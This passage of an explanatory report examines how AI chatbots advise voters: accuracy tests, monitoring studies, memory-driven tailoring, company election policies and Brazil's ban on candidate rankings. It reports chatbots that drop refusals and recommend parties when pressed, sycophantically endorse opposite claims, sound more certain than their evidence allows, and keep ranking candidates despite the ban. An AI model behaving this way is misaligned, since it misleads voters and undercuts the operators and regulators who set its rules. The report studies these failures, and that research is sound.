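The number of parties also matters, because a chatbot that can only identify the correct part of the political spectrum will usually pick the wrong party when three or four parties share it. Van der Burgt described this pattern in the Netherlands. It also explains most of Gemini's disagreements with the expert model, in which both chose parties on the same side of the spectrum. The main exception was a sizeable group whom the expert model matched with the SPD and Gemini matched with the CDU/CSU. Both tests are consistent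 with chatbots placing voters roughly correctly on the spectrum but lacking precise information about the parties.

### When the evidence on a party is poor

To match voters with parties, a chatbot has to report the parties' positions correctly, and the pages it works from may be good or bad. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, tested this step separately. They took party positions and the parties' own explanations of them from Wahl-O-Mat and StemWijzer for the 2025 German and Dutch elections. They then gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Flash a passage to work from and asked what a party thinks about an issue.

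The researchers altered the passages to imitate the results of a bad web search. Three smaller AI models graded each answer through yes-or-no questions, with the majority deciding. The questions covered whether the answer represented the passage accurately, added praise or criticism, and sounded as certain as the evidence allowed. These are the average scores for the German election.

| What the model received | Average score |
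|---|---|
| A clear passage on the party's position | 97% |
| The clear passage among four similar but irrelevant ones | Within 1 point of 97% |
| A passage giving the position of an ideologically distant party instead | Within 1 point of 97% |
| No passage on the party's position | 86% |
| A vague passage | 85% |
| The clear passage plus one that contradicts it | 80% |

Each score is the share of checks passed, so a score of 80 percent does not mean that one answer in five was wrong. Claude scored 91.8 percent overall, GPT-5.4 91.3 percent and Qwen 86.6 percent. The models scored highest on avoiding praise and criticism, at 98 percent, and lowest on matching certainty to the evidence, at 85 percent. Their weakness is that they sound too sure when evidence is lacking, which voters can't easily detect.

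The models also tended to tone down strong political language. A mild paraphrase of a harsh demand may lead a voter to believe that two neighbouring parties are closer than they are, and the chatbots had difficulty telling such parties apart in the Dutch and German tests. Peters and colleagues found that the failures varied with the party's name and the language of the answer, so some of the difference between parties must come from the models and not from the passages.

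The high score in the third row comes from a test in which the researchers replaced a party's position with a distant opponent's, and the models mostly reported the position in the passage. This is good behaviour for a model that should follow its source, but the model will probably repeat a false page about a candidate just as faithfully.

Clear passages are usual for a national party with a published manifesto, but not for a local party. According to NL Times' *voting aid* page, the Data Protection Authority warned that chatbots ignored local parties in the Dutch municipal elections of March 2026. Several people had also built voting aids on language models, with worse results. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken* (2026), a parliamentary question-and-answer document, the minister shared an MP's concern that such aids gave advice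 full of errors and named parties that did not exist. One of them, keus.nl, ran on Claude. According to Ministerie van BZK's *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker (ChristenUnie) over het bericht dat AI-gegenereerde stemhulpen kiezers misleiden* (2026), a ministry memo, the founder took the site offline and called it an interesting experiment that still had too many flaws. The memo adds that some of the aids covered subjects that a municipal council does not decide.

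The minister argued that the answers stay unreliable even under very strict instructions. That may be too sweeping, since the models in *Polistemics* did well with clear passages. Someone building a voting aid for Gouda could collect the programme of every party on the ballot and give the model only those. A general chatbot has to find the programmes itself, and they may not be online.

### Chatbots that decline at first

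Companies often try to make their chatbots decline to recommend a party or candidate. In 2024 OpenAI wrote that it had instructed ChatGPT not to "express political preferences or recommend candidates even when asked explicitly". Atkinson and Saproza found that the models they tried usually recommended a party when pressed. When BBC Wales tested chatbots with fictional voters, chatbots that at first declined to recommend a party later recommended one.

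This makes refusal rates from single-question tests hard to interpret. Suppose a chatbot declines 90 percent of first requests but gives a recommendation to half of the people who ask again. In a test with one question per voter, 10 percent would get a recommendation. If everyone it refuses asks once more, 55 percent would get one (10 + 0.5 × 90). A voter who comes back with more details about her views is also likely to care more about the answer than one who gives up.

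When the Los Angeles voter interviewed by the Philadelphia Inquirer asked Claude for advice, it first gave her sources to read, and recommended Karen Bass for mayor only after further questions. Her main aim was to keep Spencer Pratt out of the top two. A voting advice application could not have handled that request, because the distance rule finds the candidate closest to the voter without accounting for what other voters are likely to do.

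Keeping Pratt out required both Bass and Nithya Raman to finish ahead of him. The voter could best help achieve this by choosing whichever of the two was closer to falling behind him, even if she preferred the other.

This single anecdote doesn't show how often Claude recommends candidates, but it suggests that a conversation can move from information to advice without a clear break. If a voter has said what she wants and asks which candidate makes it more likely, a chatbot that lists the relevant facts has almost answered her. A rule against naming a candidate would then leave most of the chatbot's influence in place.

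### Whether chatbots should give this advice

The argument for asking a chatbot how to vote starts with the time it takes to become informed. Learning where seven or 15 parties stand on dozens of issues takes many hours, and a single vote almost never decides an election, so many people sensibly don't bother. Voting advice applications take only a few minutes, and research at Utrecht University found that people feel better informed after using one and are more likely to vote. But Atkinson and Saproza point to studies showing that the main users of these applications are young, highly educated and already interested in politics. Far more people have a chatbot on their phone, including many who would never look for Wahl-O-Mat, and the German results suggest that the least interested voters have the most to gain.

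It is less certain that those voters will ask a chatbot. In the American poll by Change Research, undecided voters were less likely than others to plan to use one to learn about candidates. If chatbots mostly attract people who already follow politics, they will have the same problem as the websites.

Fixed questionnaires also cover only the issues their designers chose, so a voter can't add a concern they left out. Jianlong Zhu, a computer scientist at Saarland University, told Euronews that someone who doesn't understand 10 of the 38 statements in Wahl-O-Mat will end up clicking at random on those. A chatbot can explain the terms and ask follow-up questions. In Zhu's research, participants without a university education were more likely to enjoy using a chatbot and to feel more informed afterwards, though a wrong answer can also make people feel informed.

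The main objection to chatbot recommendations is that they are opaque. In the worked example above, anyone can see that Party B won because the voter gave climate the highest weight, and that a different weight would reverse the result. A chatbot will also explain its recommendation if asked, but it generates the explanation the same way as any other text, so the stated reasons may not be what produced the recommendation. Nobody outside Google can establish why Gemini recommended the AfD to so many Germans. Atkinson and Saproza worry that a company could use this opacity to push voters toward the "right" parties while appearing neutral.

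When chatbots concentrate their recommendations on two parties, even a small number of followers could shift seats. The Netherlands divides 150 seats in proportion to votes, so 1 percent of the vote is worth about a seat and a half. If 5 percent of voters followed chatbots that behaved as in the Dutch test, the two favoured parties would get 2.8 percent of the national vote from this group, or about four seats. If the chatbots had matched every profile to its own party, those two parties would have got about one seat. D66 and the PVV won 26 seats each in 2025, so a swing of three seats could have changed which party was largest. This is an upper estimate, because it assumes that everyone follows the advice and that real users are spread evenly across parties. Experiments on persuasion are a better guide to how many people would follow it.

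Van der Burgt wants chatbots to refuse to give voting advice, as they refuse to help with improvised weapons, and Brazil has banned chatbots from giving such advice. The comparison with weapons goes too far. Voting advice does harm when it is wrong or slanted, and both faults can be measured and reduced, whereas a bomb recipe is dangerous because it works. Refusing also helps only if the chatbot still refuses when asked again.

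Zhu's middle position is that people should ask chatbots about parties but not ask them for a recommendation. Some researchers have built tools for this kind of use. Naomi Kamoen of Tilburg University helped develop a chatbot that explains difficult terms in Dutch election statements, using answers that researchers wrote in advance. Wahl.Chat, which Michel Schimpf and colleagues launched before the 2025 German election, generates its answers from party manifestos and tells the user when a party has not addressed a point. The tool can still make mistakes, and Schimpf concedes that a determined user can push it into giving a biased answer.

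These tools can all match voters to parties without a language model. A chatbot could explain each statement, let the voter add issues and record her positions, and then leave the calculation to the distance rule, which uses party positions that anyone can check. That would keep most of the benefits that Zhu describes and avoid Gemini's matching errors. Even with the voter's numbers, Gemini missed the closest party in 32 percent of cases.

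## How answers change over time and from one user to another

A chatbot may answer the same question differently for another user or on another day, and its answers usually leave no public record. A newspaper's readers all get the same edition, and years later anyone can look up what it told them about a candidate. A voting advice application gives the same result to everyone who enters the same answers.

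Some of the variation in chatbots' answers is due to chance, because a language model normally picks each word partly at random. Answers also change when the company updates the model or its instructions, when a search returns different pages, or when the app uses information about the user.

### The same questions every day

The largest record of chatbots' election answers dates from 2024 and covers models that are now obsolete. Researchers at MIT and Stanford wrote 573 questions about the candidates, the issues, the voting process and the likely result for *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*. They worded each question in 22 ways, once plainly and 21 times with an addition such as "I am a Democrat" or "Explain your reasoning", which made 12,606 prompts. From 23 July to 12 November, they sent about four-fifths of these prompts to 12 models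 every day and the rest once a week. Eight of the models had no internet access, one came from Perplexity and searched the web, and the researchers connected the other three to Google. Kulp (2025) puts the total at 16 million responses.

There were too many answers to read, so the researchers converted each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured its distance from the average answer to the same question. On 3 September, 24 September and 2 October, the distance jumped for some models and stayed at its new level. The October jump affected only GPT-4o and coincided with OpenAI's release of a new version. The researchers could not explain the other two.

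The 3 September jump may have come from a change in the researchers' own software rather than from the companies. It affected Claude and GPT models on the same day, although the study used fixed, dated versions of Claude, and rival companies seldom change their systems at the same time. The study's Perplexity model also changed version that day, another possible sign of a change on the researchers' side. The researchers suspect that another jump, in mid-October, came from their limit on answer length, which cut off more answers from then on.

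The new answers usually differed little from the old ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet first said that nobody could accurately predict the vote by gender, and later apologised and said much the same. The day-to-day variation probably mattered more to voters. Asked about recent stories that might affect Joe Biden's chances, Gemini 1.0 Pro gave his son's business dealings on one day, and classified documents, his age and the economy on another. The model had no internet access and the researchers had set its randomness to zero, so neither the news nor that setting explains the difference.

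Answers also depended on how the researchers approached a subject. Many models declined to predict the winner, so the researchers asked them how all voters, and each candidate's voters, would answer exit-poll questions. They then worked out whose supporters the model treated as more typical of the electorate. GPT-4o tended to treat Donald Trump's supporters as more typical on questions about how well the federal government was working, and Kamala Harris's on issues such as education or climate change.

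Every model's answers changed when the question included a party or an identity. Gemini 1.0 Pro's answers changed the most and GPT-4's generally the least. When asked about the health care debate, Claude 3.5 Sonnet told a self-described Democrat that Medicare for All had gained support among progressives. It gave a self-described Republican a list of Republican priorities, including lower costs and health savings accounts. The two answers shared most of their facts but differed in order and emphasis.

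The researchers collected these results through developer interfaces. They decided against testing the apps, partly because they would have needed new accounts every day to keep earlier chats from affecting the answers. Chara Podimata, one of the researchers, told Kulp that studies like this should be done for every US election.

Similar projects ran in 2026. Voting Monitor's *2026 Senate Toss-Ups* describes daily tests of consumer AI products, totaling 274,931 responses, on the races that decided control of the Senate. The LLM Election Observatory asked chatbots questions that closely follow those of the 2024 study, such as what the repercussions of the midterms would be. A study of chatbot memory, described below, uses the Observatory's answers from September 2026.

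### Sudden changes in refusals

Refusals are easier to track than changes in the meaning of answers. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built AI Watchman, the project that detected the brief rise in GPT-5's refusals on abortion. About every two weeks, it sends 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek with the instruction "repeat after me:" and counts how often each model declines. It also checks OpenAI's separate moderation filter weekly.

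GPT-5 refused 1.2 percent of the pages and GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 percent. DeepSeek refused about 31 percent of pages on subjects that China censors, compared with 0.4 percent for GPT-5. Refusal rates also changed suddenly. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent, while GPT-5's did not rise. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose from zero to 20 percent, just as Texas legislators passed a bill that lets people sue distributors of abortion pills. GPT-4.1's refusals on abortion reached 30 percent a week later. OpenAI had not announced any change, and the timing alone doesn't show that the bill was connected to the increases.

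GPT-5's 20 percent amounts to two Wikipedia pages, each sent once. To find out whether such refusals were flukes, Dai and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 several pages, 100 times each. It explicitly refused "Abortion" 88 times and evaded the request the other 12, refused "History of abortion" every time, and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although AI Watchman had never recorded a refusal of that page. GPT-4.1's refusals were therefore not flukes, but a single test would miss a refusal rate like that one a quarter of the time. The reruns can't show when the change happened, because nobody had sent the pages 100 times each in August.

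The test also differs from what voters do with chatbots. A model that refuses to copy out an article on abortion may still explain a candidate's abortion policy. GPT-5 also sometimes replaced or cut parts of a text without saying so, and AI Watchman did not count these changes as refusals, so the refusal rate can fall while some answers still leave material out.

### Differences between places

In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) tested whether people in different places see different political content. Just before the 2024 European and US elections, they used automated browsers with local internet connections in five EU countries and 15 US counties to enter neutral queries, such as "european parliament parties", into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo. They then counted which parties the results mentioned.

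In Europe, the radical right's share of mentions on Google was about 30 percentage points higher than its share in the polls and 17 points higher than its share of media coverage. In the US, the search engines' mentions of the two parties differed little between Republican and Democratic areas. The slant in search results therefore seems to have been much the same for everyone, at least within one country.

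The evidence on chatbots is much thinner, consisting of 205 answers from ChatGPT and Copilot. For Europe, the researchers mostly used each country's language as a proxy for the user's location. ChatGPT mentioned the radical right more than its polling numbers justified, but no more than the media did. The researchers did not measure tone, so some of these mentions may be critical. Refusal rates varied a lot between countries. These results do not show that a chatbot responds differently to users in Lisbon and Warsaw who ask in the same language.

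### What the user says and what the chatbot remembers

On political topics, sycophancy is clearest when the question includes the user's opinion. In Forum AI's test, ChatGPT endorsed two opposite claims about voter ID laws, but Claude and Gemini endorsed neither, so the behaviour isn't inevitable.

Saved memory could have the same effect even if the user states no opinion. The app keeps notes from earlier chats about things like the user's job or reading habits, and gives them to the model along with a new question. OpenAI introduced the feature in 2024, and most of its rivals have copied it.

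Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, tested how a single sentence in a model's memory affects the sources it cites. Six current models, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, answered five of the Observatory's questions about the midterms, each with the same ten search results. Nine results were balanced between left, centre and right, and one contained a false claim or conspiracy theory. Hagar ran every combination of model, question and memory ten times, for 3,000 runs in all. The balance scale in the table runs from −1, when the first three sources all lean left, to +1, when they all lean right.

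| What the memory said about the user | Change compared with no memory |
|---|---|
| Likes to read a named publisher | Publisher among the first three sources in 33 to 39 more answers per 100 |
| Is a Republican | 0.125 to the right |
| Is a Democrat | 0.035 to the left, which could be chance |
| Distrusts mainstream media and has a theory about the midterms' integrity | 0.123 to the right, and the false article cited in 6 more answers per 100 |
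| Is a professor, or an estate agent | No clear change |
| Keeps a houseplant | No detectable change |

The shift for Republicans is equivalent to replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in about one of every five answers. Every model's sources leaned left without any memory, which may be why the Democratic memory changed so little. With the distrustful memory, Claude Opus 5.5 cited the false articles in 54 percent of its answers, up from 24 percent, while the OpenAI models never cited them. Hagar counted any citation, so Claude may have been warning readers about some of these articles. Hagar ran the models in test software, not in the companies' apps, where memories are longer and messier.

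For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026), 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked it the same election questions in their own accounts during the last four days before the midterms, twice with memory on and twice with it off. They had told the researchers, but not ChatGPT, which party they supported. Two AI judges, which were not given the memory setting, rated each answer's slant on a seven-point scale.

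With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, less than a tenth of a point on the rating scale. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average answer with memory was friendlier to the user's party than about 54 percent of the answers without it. When asked for voting advice, ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers. The slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised, since their tone and sources hardly differed.

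These figures are preliminary, and an average can understate the effect on some people. Some participants' saved chats probably held no clue to their politics. If only a quarter of participants had left such clues, and the answers the rest received did not change, the average shift for that quarter would have been about four times the overall average.

### Whether chatbots tell people what they want to hear

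There is evidence that chatbots adjust their emphasis and choice of sources to the user, and that some will endorse an opinion included in the user's question. They are much less likely to accept false claims about elections to please the user, as the Brennan Center's test of conspiracy theories showed.

The tailoring in the ChatGPT test is also small compared with how one-sided people's conversations with each other can be. Mutz and Martin found that people seldom encounter disagreement from spouses and close friends. A chatbot that leans slightly towards the user's party may still present more of the other side than the user hears at home. But people usually know their relatives' politics and can allow for them, while a chatbot user with memory switched on has no untailored answer to compare and cannot see what the chatbot left out.

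Sarah Cen, who led the 2024 study, suggested to Kulp that a chatbot should begin with a fairly generic answer to a political question and let the conversation shape the rest. This would give people with different politics the same starting point, but they could still steer the chatbot towards the answer they wanted.

### The case for continuous monitoring

Metaxa and Engler argue that one-off tests of chatbots aren't enough, because the answers change without notice, disappear after use, depend on the software around the model and differ between users. They propose sending the same questions to many models every day or week and saving the answers, much as social scientists follow the same families for decades.

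The best argument for collecting chatbot answers as they are given is that researchers cannot recover them later. Nobody can now find out what ChatGPT would have told an Ohio voter in October 2024 unless someone asked at the time. States United noticed Google's switch from summaries to links in February 2026 only because it was already collecting answers. CyberScoop reported that the change appeared in incognito mode, so people signed in to their accounts may have seen something different.

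Monitoring chatbots is expensive because researchers have to repeat each question. Based on preliminary research, Metaxa and Engler suggest asking each one 15 to 25 times to get a reliable result. Suppose a chatbot refuses a question 30 percent of the time, and this rate stays constant. If researchers ask the question once a week, the chatbot's policy will seem to change every few weeks. If they ask it 20 times a week, the measured refusal rate will usually be between 10 and 50 percent, which is precise enough to detect a sudden ban but not a modest shift.

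The 2024 study used about $45,000 worth of access, including free credits, to ask each prompt once per round. Asking every prompt 20 times per round would have cost about $900,000 at the same prices. With roughly the original budget, the researchers could have asked each of the 573 questions 22 times in its plain form instead of once in each of 22 forms. That would have told them more about how answers vary by chance, but nothing about how they vary with the user's identity.

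Outside researchers also can't see the companies' filters, the full text of their system prompts, the exact version of the model behind an app or what an app has stored about a user. AlgorithmWatch reported in *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* (2024) that limited access to data "greatly restricted" its study of chatbots other than Copilot. Metaxa and Engler want companies to offer cheaper access for research and legislators to protect researchers from lawsuits. They run a monitoring project, so they would benefit from both, but the obstacles they describe are real.

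Regular monitoring would still miss personalisation if the questions came from accounts with no history. To detect it, researchers would need volunteers to ask from their own accounts, as in the ChatGPT test, and would have to recruit them again for each round. Researchers also have to guess what voters ask. Penn Mediated's *LLM Civic Discourse Convening* calls for large studies of how people use chatbots, so that automated questions resemble real ones. Chatbot companies already have many of the real questions in their users' chat histories.

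## Company policies and laws on political answers

When a monitoring project finds that a chatbot's political answers have changed, the cause is often a decision by the company that runs it. Most of these decisions since 2024 have loosened restrictions. During that year's elections, several companies had their chatbots decline election questions or send people to official websites, but by 2026 most chatbots answered them. Governments have largely left the choice to the companies. The main exception is Brazil, where the electoral court ruled in March 2026 that chatbots may not rank or recommend candidates, even when a user asks. Several chatbots continued to do so after the ruling.

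### From sending voters elsewhere to answering them

Google was the strictest of the big companies in 2024. In March, it began limiting the election questions that Gemini would answer and suggested that people try Google Search instead. The filter was inconsistent. In Brazil's municipal elections, Gemini answered questions about some candidates but not others, according to the blog mundo1phone (2026). That may be worse than having no filter, since users can get information about some candidates but not their rivals. Microsoft's blocking layer on Copilot, which researchers noticed in May 2024, served much the same purpose.

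OpenAI let ChatGPT discuss politics but referred people to other sources for voting procedures and election results. Americans who asked where or how to vote got a link to CanIVote.org, a site run by the National Association of Secretaries of State. OpenAI (2024) counted about 1 million ChatGPT responses with that referral in the month before the US election. On Election Day and the day after, about 2 million responses told people to check the Associated Press, Reuters or similar sources for results. These counts don't show how many people followed the advice.

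In 2026 OpenAI began putting election facts directly into ChatGPT's answers. *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two data feeds. One brings live Associated Press vote counts into ChatGPT for the US and Brazil after the polls close. The other, for US elections only, supplies registration rules, deadlines and voting locations from Democracy Works, the nonprofit behind TurboVote. The nonprofit works with state and local officials to track changes such as redrawn congressional maps (Democracy Works, 2026), which is the information the voter in Memphis needed.

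The feed leaves out local elections in places with 5,000 people or fewer, where chatbots probably have the fewest web pages to use instead. OpenAI announced that it was live on 20 October, only two weeks before the midterms and after registration had closed in Tennessee and several other states. Four days later the Washington Post published its test of voter guides, in which ChatGPT made serious mistakes, although the journalists may have collected those answers before the feed started.

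ChatGPT began carrying ads in 2026, but OpenAI does not accept political ones. That promise covers only "this cycle", so the company could sell political ads in 2028 without breaking it. OpenAI also forbids "scaled campaign messaging", meaning mass-produced messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, though campaigns may use ChatGPT for planning, translation and everyday writing. Bernard (2026) points out in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that these rules are looser than the company's formal policy, which bans any use for political campaigning.

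OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, covers political content in their answers. The December 2025 version tells ChatGPT to be objective by default, with the user in control, and not to steer people through selective emphasis or omission, or by refusing to engage with a topic because it is politically sensitive. On 29 October 2026, five days before the midterms, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had retired much of the detailed style guidance, because more capable models need judgment in situations the instructions don't cover. Honesty and human agency partly overlap with political objectivity, but outsiders will find it harder to test a chatbot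 against a broad value than against a specific rule.

Anthropic relies on Claude's banner for voting logistics and on web search for recent information. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that the company asked its models more than 600 questions about the US midterms (about 200 prompts in three wordings each). Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92 percent of them and Sonnet 4.6 for 95 percent, so each answered between 30 and 50 from memory. Searching also doesn't guarantee a good answer. Sonnet 4.6 was in the weaker group of models in ISD's June test, although it may have searched less often through the developer interface.

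Anthropic also tested whether Claude follows the company's election rules, using 300 harmful requests, such as writing election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as drafting campaign content. Opus 4.7 responded properly to all 600, and Sonnet 4.6 to all but about one. In longer simulated conversations, in which someone tries step by step to set up an influence campaign, the two models responded properly 90 to 94 percent of the time.

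Google now has different policies for different products. When Bernard checked in June, Gemini and AI Mode answered election questions, while ordinary Google Search left out AI text. States United had seen the search page change in early February. Before the change, summaries averaged about 225 words and cited an average of 3.7 sources. Afterwards, a nine-word line introduced an average of 9.6 links. Later that month, written summaries returned on a few days before disappearing again.

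States United complains that explanations disappeared along with the errors. Just over half of the summaries had mentioned the state's official election site, and none of the lists did. That comparison overstates the loss, because the lists still contained an average of 1.6 links to state government pages, though voters have to pick them out without help. States United also asked Google's AI why the format had changed, and treats its reply, which mentioned both accuracy and making AI search easier to monetise, as the company's rationale. The reply is poor evidence of Google's reasons, because the model probably had no access to the company's discussions and would produce a plausible reason either way.

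Google's search summaries, AI Mode and the Gemini app all run on Gemini 3, according to its *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), a compliance plan for Brazil's electoral court, so Google is unlikely to be withholding the summaries for lack of a capable model. It more likely withholds them because people who search Google, unlike people who open Gemini, have not chosen to ask an AI.

The other companies have published much less. In June, Bernard found that Meta's 2026 election statement covered advertising labels and influence campaigns but no safeguards for Meta AI. Microsoft had not updated the commitments it made before the 2024 elections. Perplexity opened an election hub in November 2024 with data from the Associated Press and Democracy Works, but the hub was no longer active. Elon Musk's xAI had no clear election policy, and its chatbot Grok would readily endorse candidates. After five secretaries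 of state complained in August 2024 that Grok had spread false information about ballot deadlines, it began pointing people with election questions to Vote.gov.

### How companies score even-handedness

Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 scored 95 percent and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96 percent for even-handedness, which means treating opposing political views with equal depth and care. The test uses pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposite political sides. One might ask for an essay in favour of stricter voter ID laws and the other for an essay against them. An AI model compares the two answers, and the score is the share of pairs it judges even-handed. A model that defends one position at length and gives the other a single sentence scores poorly. Anthropic has published its method and prompts, so anyone can rerun the test.

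*Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes OpenAI's test, which uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from neutral to strongly slanted. An AI model grades each answer on its own, checking whether it dismisses the user's view, inflames it, presents political opinions as the tested model's own, covers only one side, or refuses without good reason.

OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias. Most of those answers are about recipes, homework or code, so the figure understates how often political answers show bias. If one answer in a thousand involved politics, 0.01 percent of all answers would equal a tenth of the political ones.

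Both companies count refusals against a model. Bernard finds it hard to see why declining a topic is a symptom of bias, unless one thinks of it as censorship, a recent complaint of the American right. A better reason to penalise refusals is that a chatbot could otherwise get a perfect score for balance by refusing every political question, since it would be treating all sides identically.

An overall refusal rate can make an unbiased chatbot look more biased than a biased one. Suppose two chatbots are each given 100 pairs of prompts, with one liberal and one conservative prompt in each pair. The first refuses both prompts in ten pairs, and the second refuses only the conservative prompt in ten pairs. The first refuses 10 percent of its 200 prompts and the second refuses 5 percent, but only the second is biased. The overall rate measures how useful a chatbot is on politics, so a test of bias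 has to count refusals on each side separately.

Scores for even-handedness also depend heavily on who designs the test. Forum AI tested the same Opus 4.7 that scored 95 percent and found that its answers leaned left 13 times as often as right. Both results can be true, because Anthropic's pairs test whether Claude puts equal effort into opposite requests, while many of Forum AI's prompts were ordinary questions, which leave the model to decide what to emphasise. Forum AI's ratio also doesn't show how many answers leaned at all. Voters' questions are closer to Forum AI's, so a company can train its model to do well on pairs without fixing the slant that voters would see.

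### Balance, accuracy and pressure over bias

Treating opposing requests equally can make a chatbot less accurate when one side is better supported. An essay claiming that fraud decided the 2020 election deserves less help than one explaining why it did not, and a model that puts equal effort into both would look even-handed while misleading people. Claude gave a misleadingly balanced answer of this kind in 2024, when it said that reasonable people could disagree about voter fraud in Georgia.

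By June 2026 the problem was much smaller, though two of the six models in ISD's test still took no clear position on about a fifth of the false claims. Anthropic asks for answers that are both accurate and balanced. These aims conflict only on questions where the facts favour one side, and those questions are often the ones disputed in elections.

Companies also have political reasons to prefer balance. Bernard describes them as on the defensive against accusations from the right that their models are biased. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The same month Missouri's attorney general demanded documents from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI because some chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism.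 Pressure has also come from Democrats, including Senator Mark Warner, who wrote to technology companies in March 2026 to ask for stronger measures against deceptive election content.

The complaint about bias has some basis, since ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all leaned left in Forum AI's test. But companies have more reason to fear sounding partisan than being unhelpful or slightly wrong. An attorney general may send a company a letter over a blunt answer that happens to hurt one party, but companies rarely face consequences for a vague answer that leaves a voter misinformed. Refusing to answer used to be the safest option, but it is less safe now that critics count it as censorship.

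### Whether a chatbot should refuse

The argument for refusing to answer political questions is that it keeps chatbots from misinforming voters. Google's filter, for example, hid most of Gemini's errors about the 2024 German state elections from voters. The argument against refusing is that people who get no answer look elsewhere and may find something worse.

Both sides are right some of the time, and a little arithmetic shows when. Suppose that a chatbot would get a share *p* of voting questions wrong. If it refuses and links to the official site instead, some people follow the link and find the right answer. The remaining share, *q*, look elsewhere, and a share *e* of those end up with a wrong answer. Refusing leaves fewer people misinformed when

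*q* × *e* < *p*.

At the 51 percent error rate that Proof News reported in early 2024, refusing and giving a link almost always misleads fewer people than answering, because refusing is worse only if more than half of all users are then misled elsewhere. The two policies are much closer at the 12 percent rate of wrong or outdated answers in English that ISD found in 2026. They would mislead the same number of people if 40 percent of users ignored the link and 30 percent of those got a wrong answer elsewhere. The shift from refusing to answering between 2024 and 2026 was therefore reasonable on accuracy alone, whatever else drove it.

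The real values of *q* and *e* are unknown but probably not small. Pew's browsing data suggest that many people would ignore a link from a chatbot, and NPR found that search results left false stories unchallenged more often than chatbots did. The formula also leaves out people who give up, who believe nothing false but may not vote.

A company can set different policies for different questions. A chatbot can safely give the date of a general election, but polling places are better left to an official lookup tool or a feed like the one from Democracy Works. States United favours banners like Claude's, partly because they still work when the format changes. When a voter asks whom to vote for, the chatbot's influence matters more than its accuracy. The voter loses little if the chatbot explains the candidates' positions but declines to choose, as long as it still declines when pressed.

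### Brazil's ban on recommending candidates

On 2 March 2026, Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE), which both organises elections and judges disputes about them, approved a rule restricting the use of AI in that year's elections. The court approved it seven months before the first round of the general election on 4 October, to prevent algorithms from interfering with voters' free choice (Richter, 2026, *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*).

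The TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) forbids providers of AI systems to "rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise" candidates, parties or coalitions, even if a user asks. A second clause forbids them to give opinions, state a preference, recommend a vote, or favour or disfavour anyone, directly or indirectly. Chatbots may still explain how to vote and what candidates propose. But the wording is so broad that any list of candidates could count as a ranking, since somebody has to come first, and almost any fact about a candidate's record could count as indirect disfavour.

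Weeks later the French news agency AFP asked ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini who the best candidates were, and all three still ranked them. According to AFP's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026), ChatGPT named Tarcísio de Freitas and Romeu Zema as "technically" the best options, although Freitas had ruled out running for president. President Lula came between second and fifth on the chatbots' lists, and his main rival, Flávio Bolsonaro, came last or was missing. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is "trained not to favour candidates", and Google said that Gemini's answers do not necessarily reflect the company's views.

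*Boca de IA* (2026), by the Brazilian research group ITS Rio, compares answers from seven chatbots in March, before the rule took effect, with answers in May. The researchers opened a new free account on each service and started a new conversation for each of 12 questions. Most of the questions were about who was the best candidate for president or for governor of one of five states. The table shows the share of answers that ranked or prioritised candidates.

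| Chatbot | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |
| Average of all seven | 66% | 78% |
| Average without Meta AI | 77% | 74% |

ITS Rio stresses that chatbots ranked candidates more often after the court had banned the practice. The last row shows that Meta AI accounts for the whole increase. In March it systematically blocked election questions. In April Meta moved it to a new model, Muse Spark, and by May it ranked candidates in every answer, sometimes with a section on what people were saying on Instagram and Facebook. Three of the other six chatbots hardly changed, and a difference of one answer moves a chatbot's figure by eight or nine points. The ban seems to have had little effect in its first two months, and Meta probably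 either overlooked it or didn't let it delay the new model.

The figures also include answers that most people would not call advice. No court had yet interpreted the rule, so ITS Rio counted any ranking, whatever its basis. In one published example, Claude declines to say who is best, then goes through the main candidates in the polls, starting with the leader, as a newspaper would. This order does slightly favour the front runners, though, and candidates of small parties, such as Samara Martins and Hertz Dias, rarely appeared at all.

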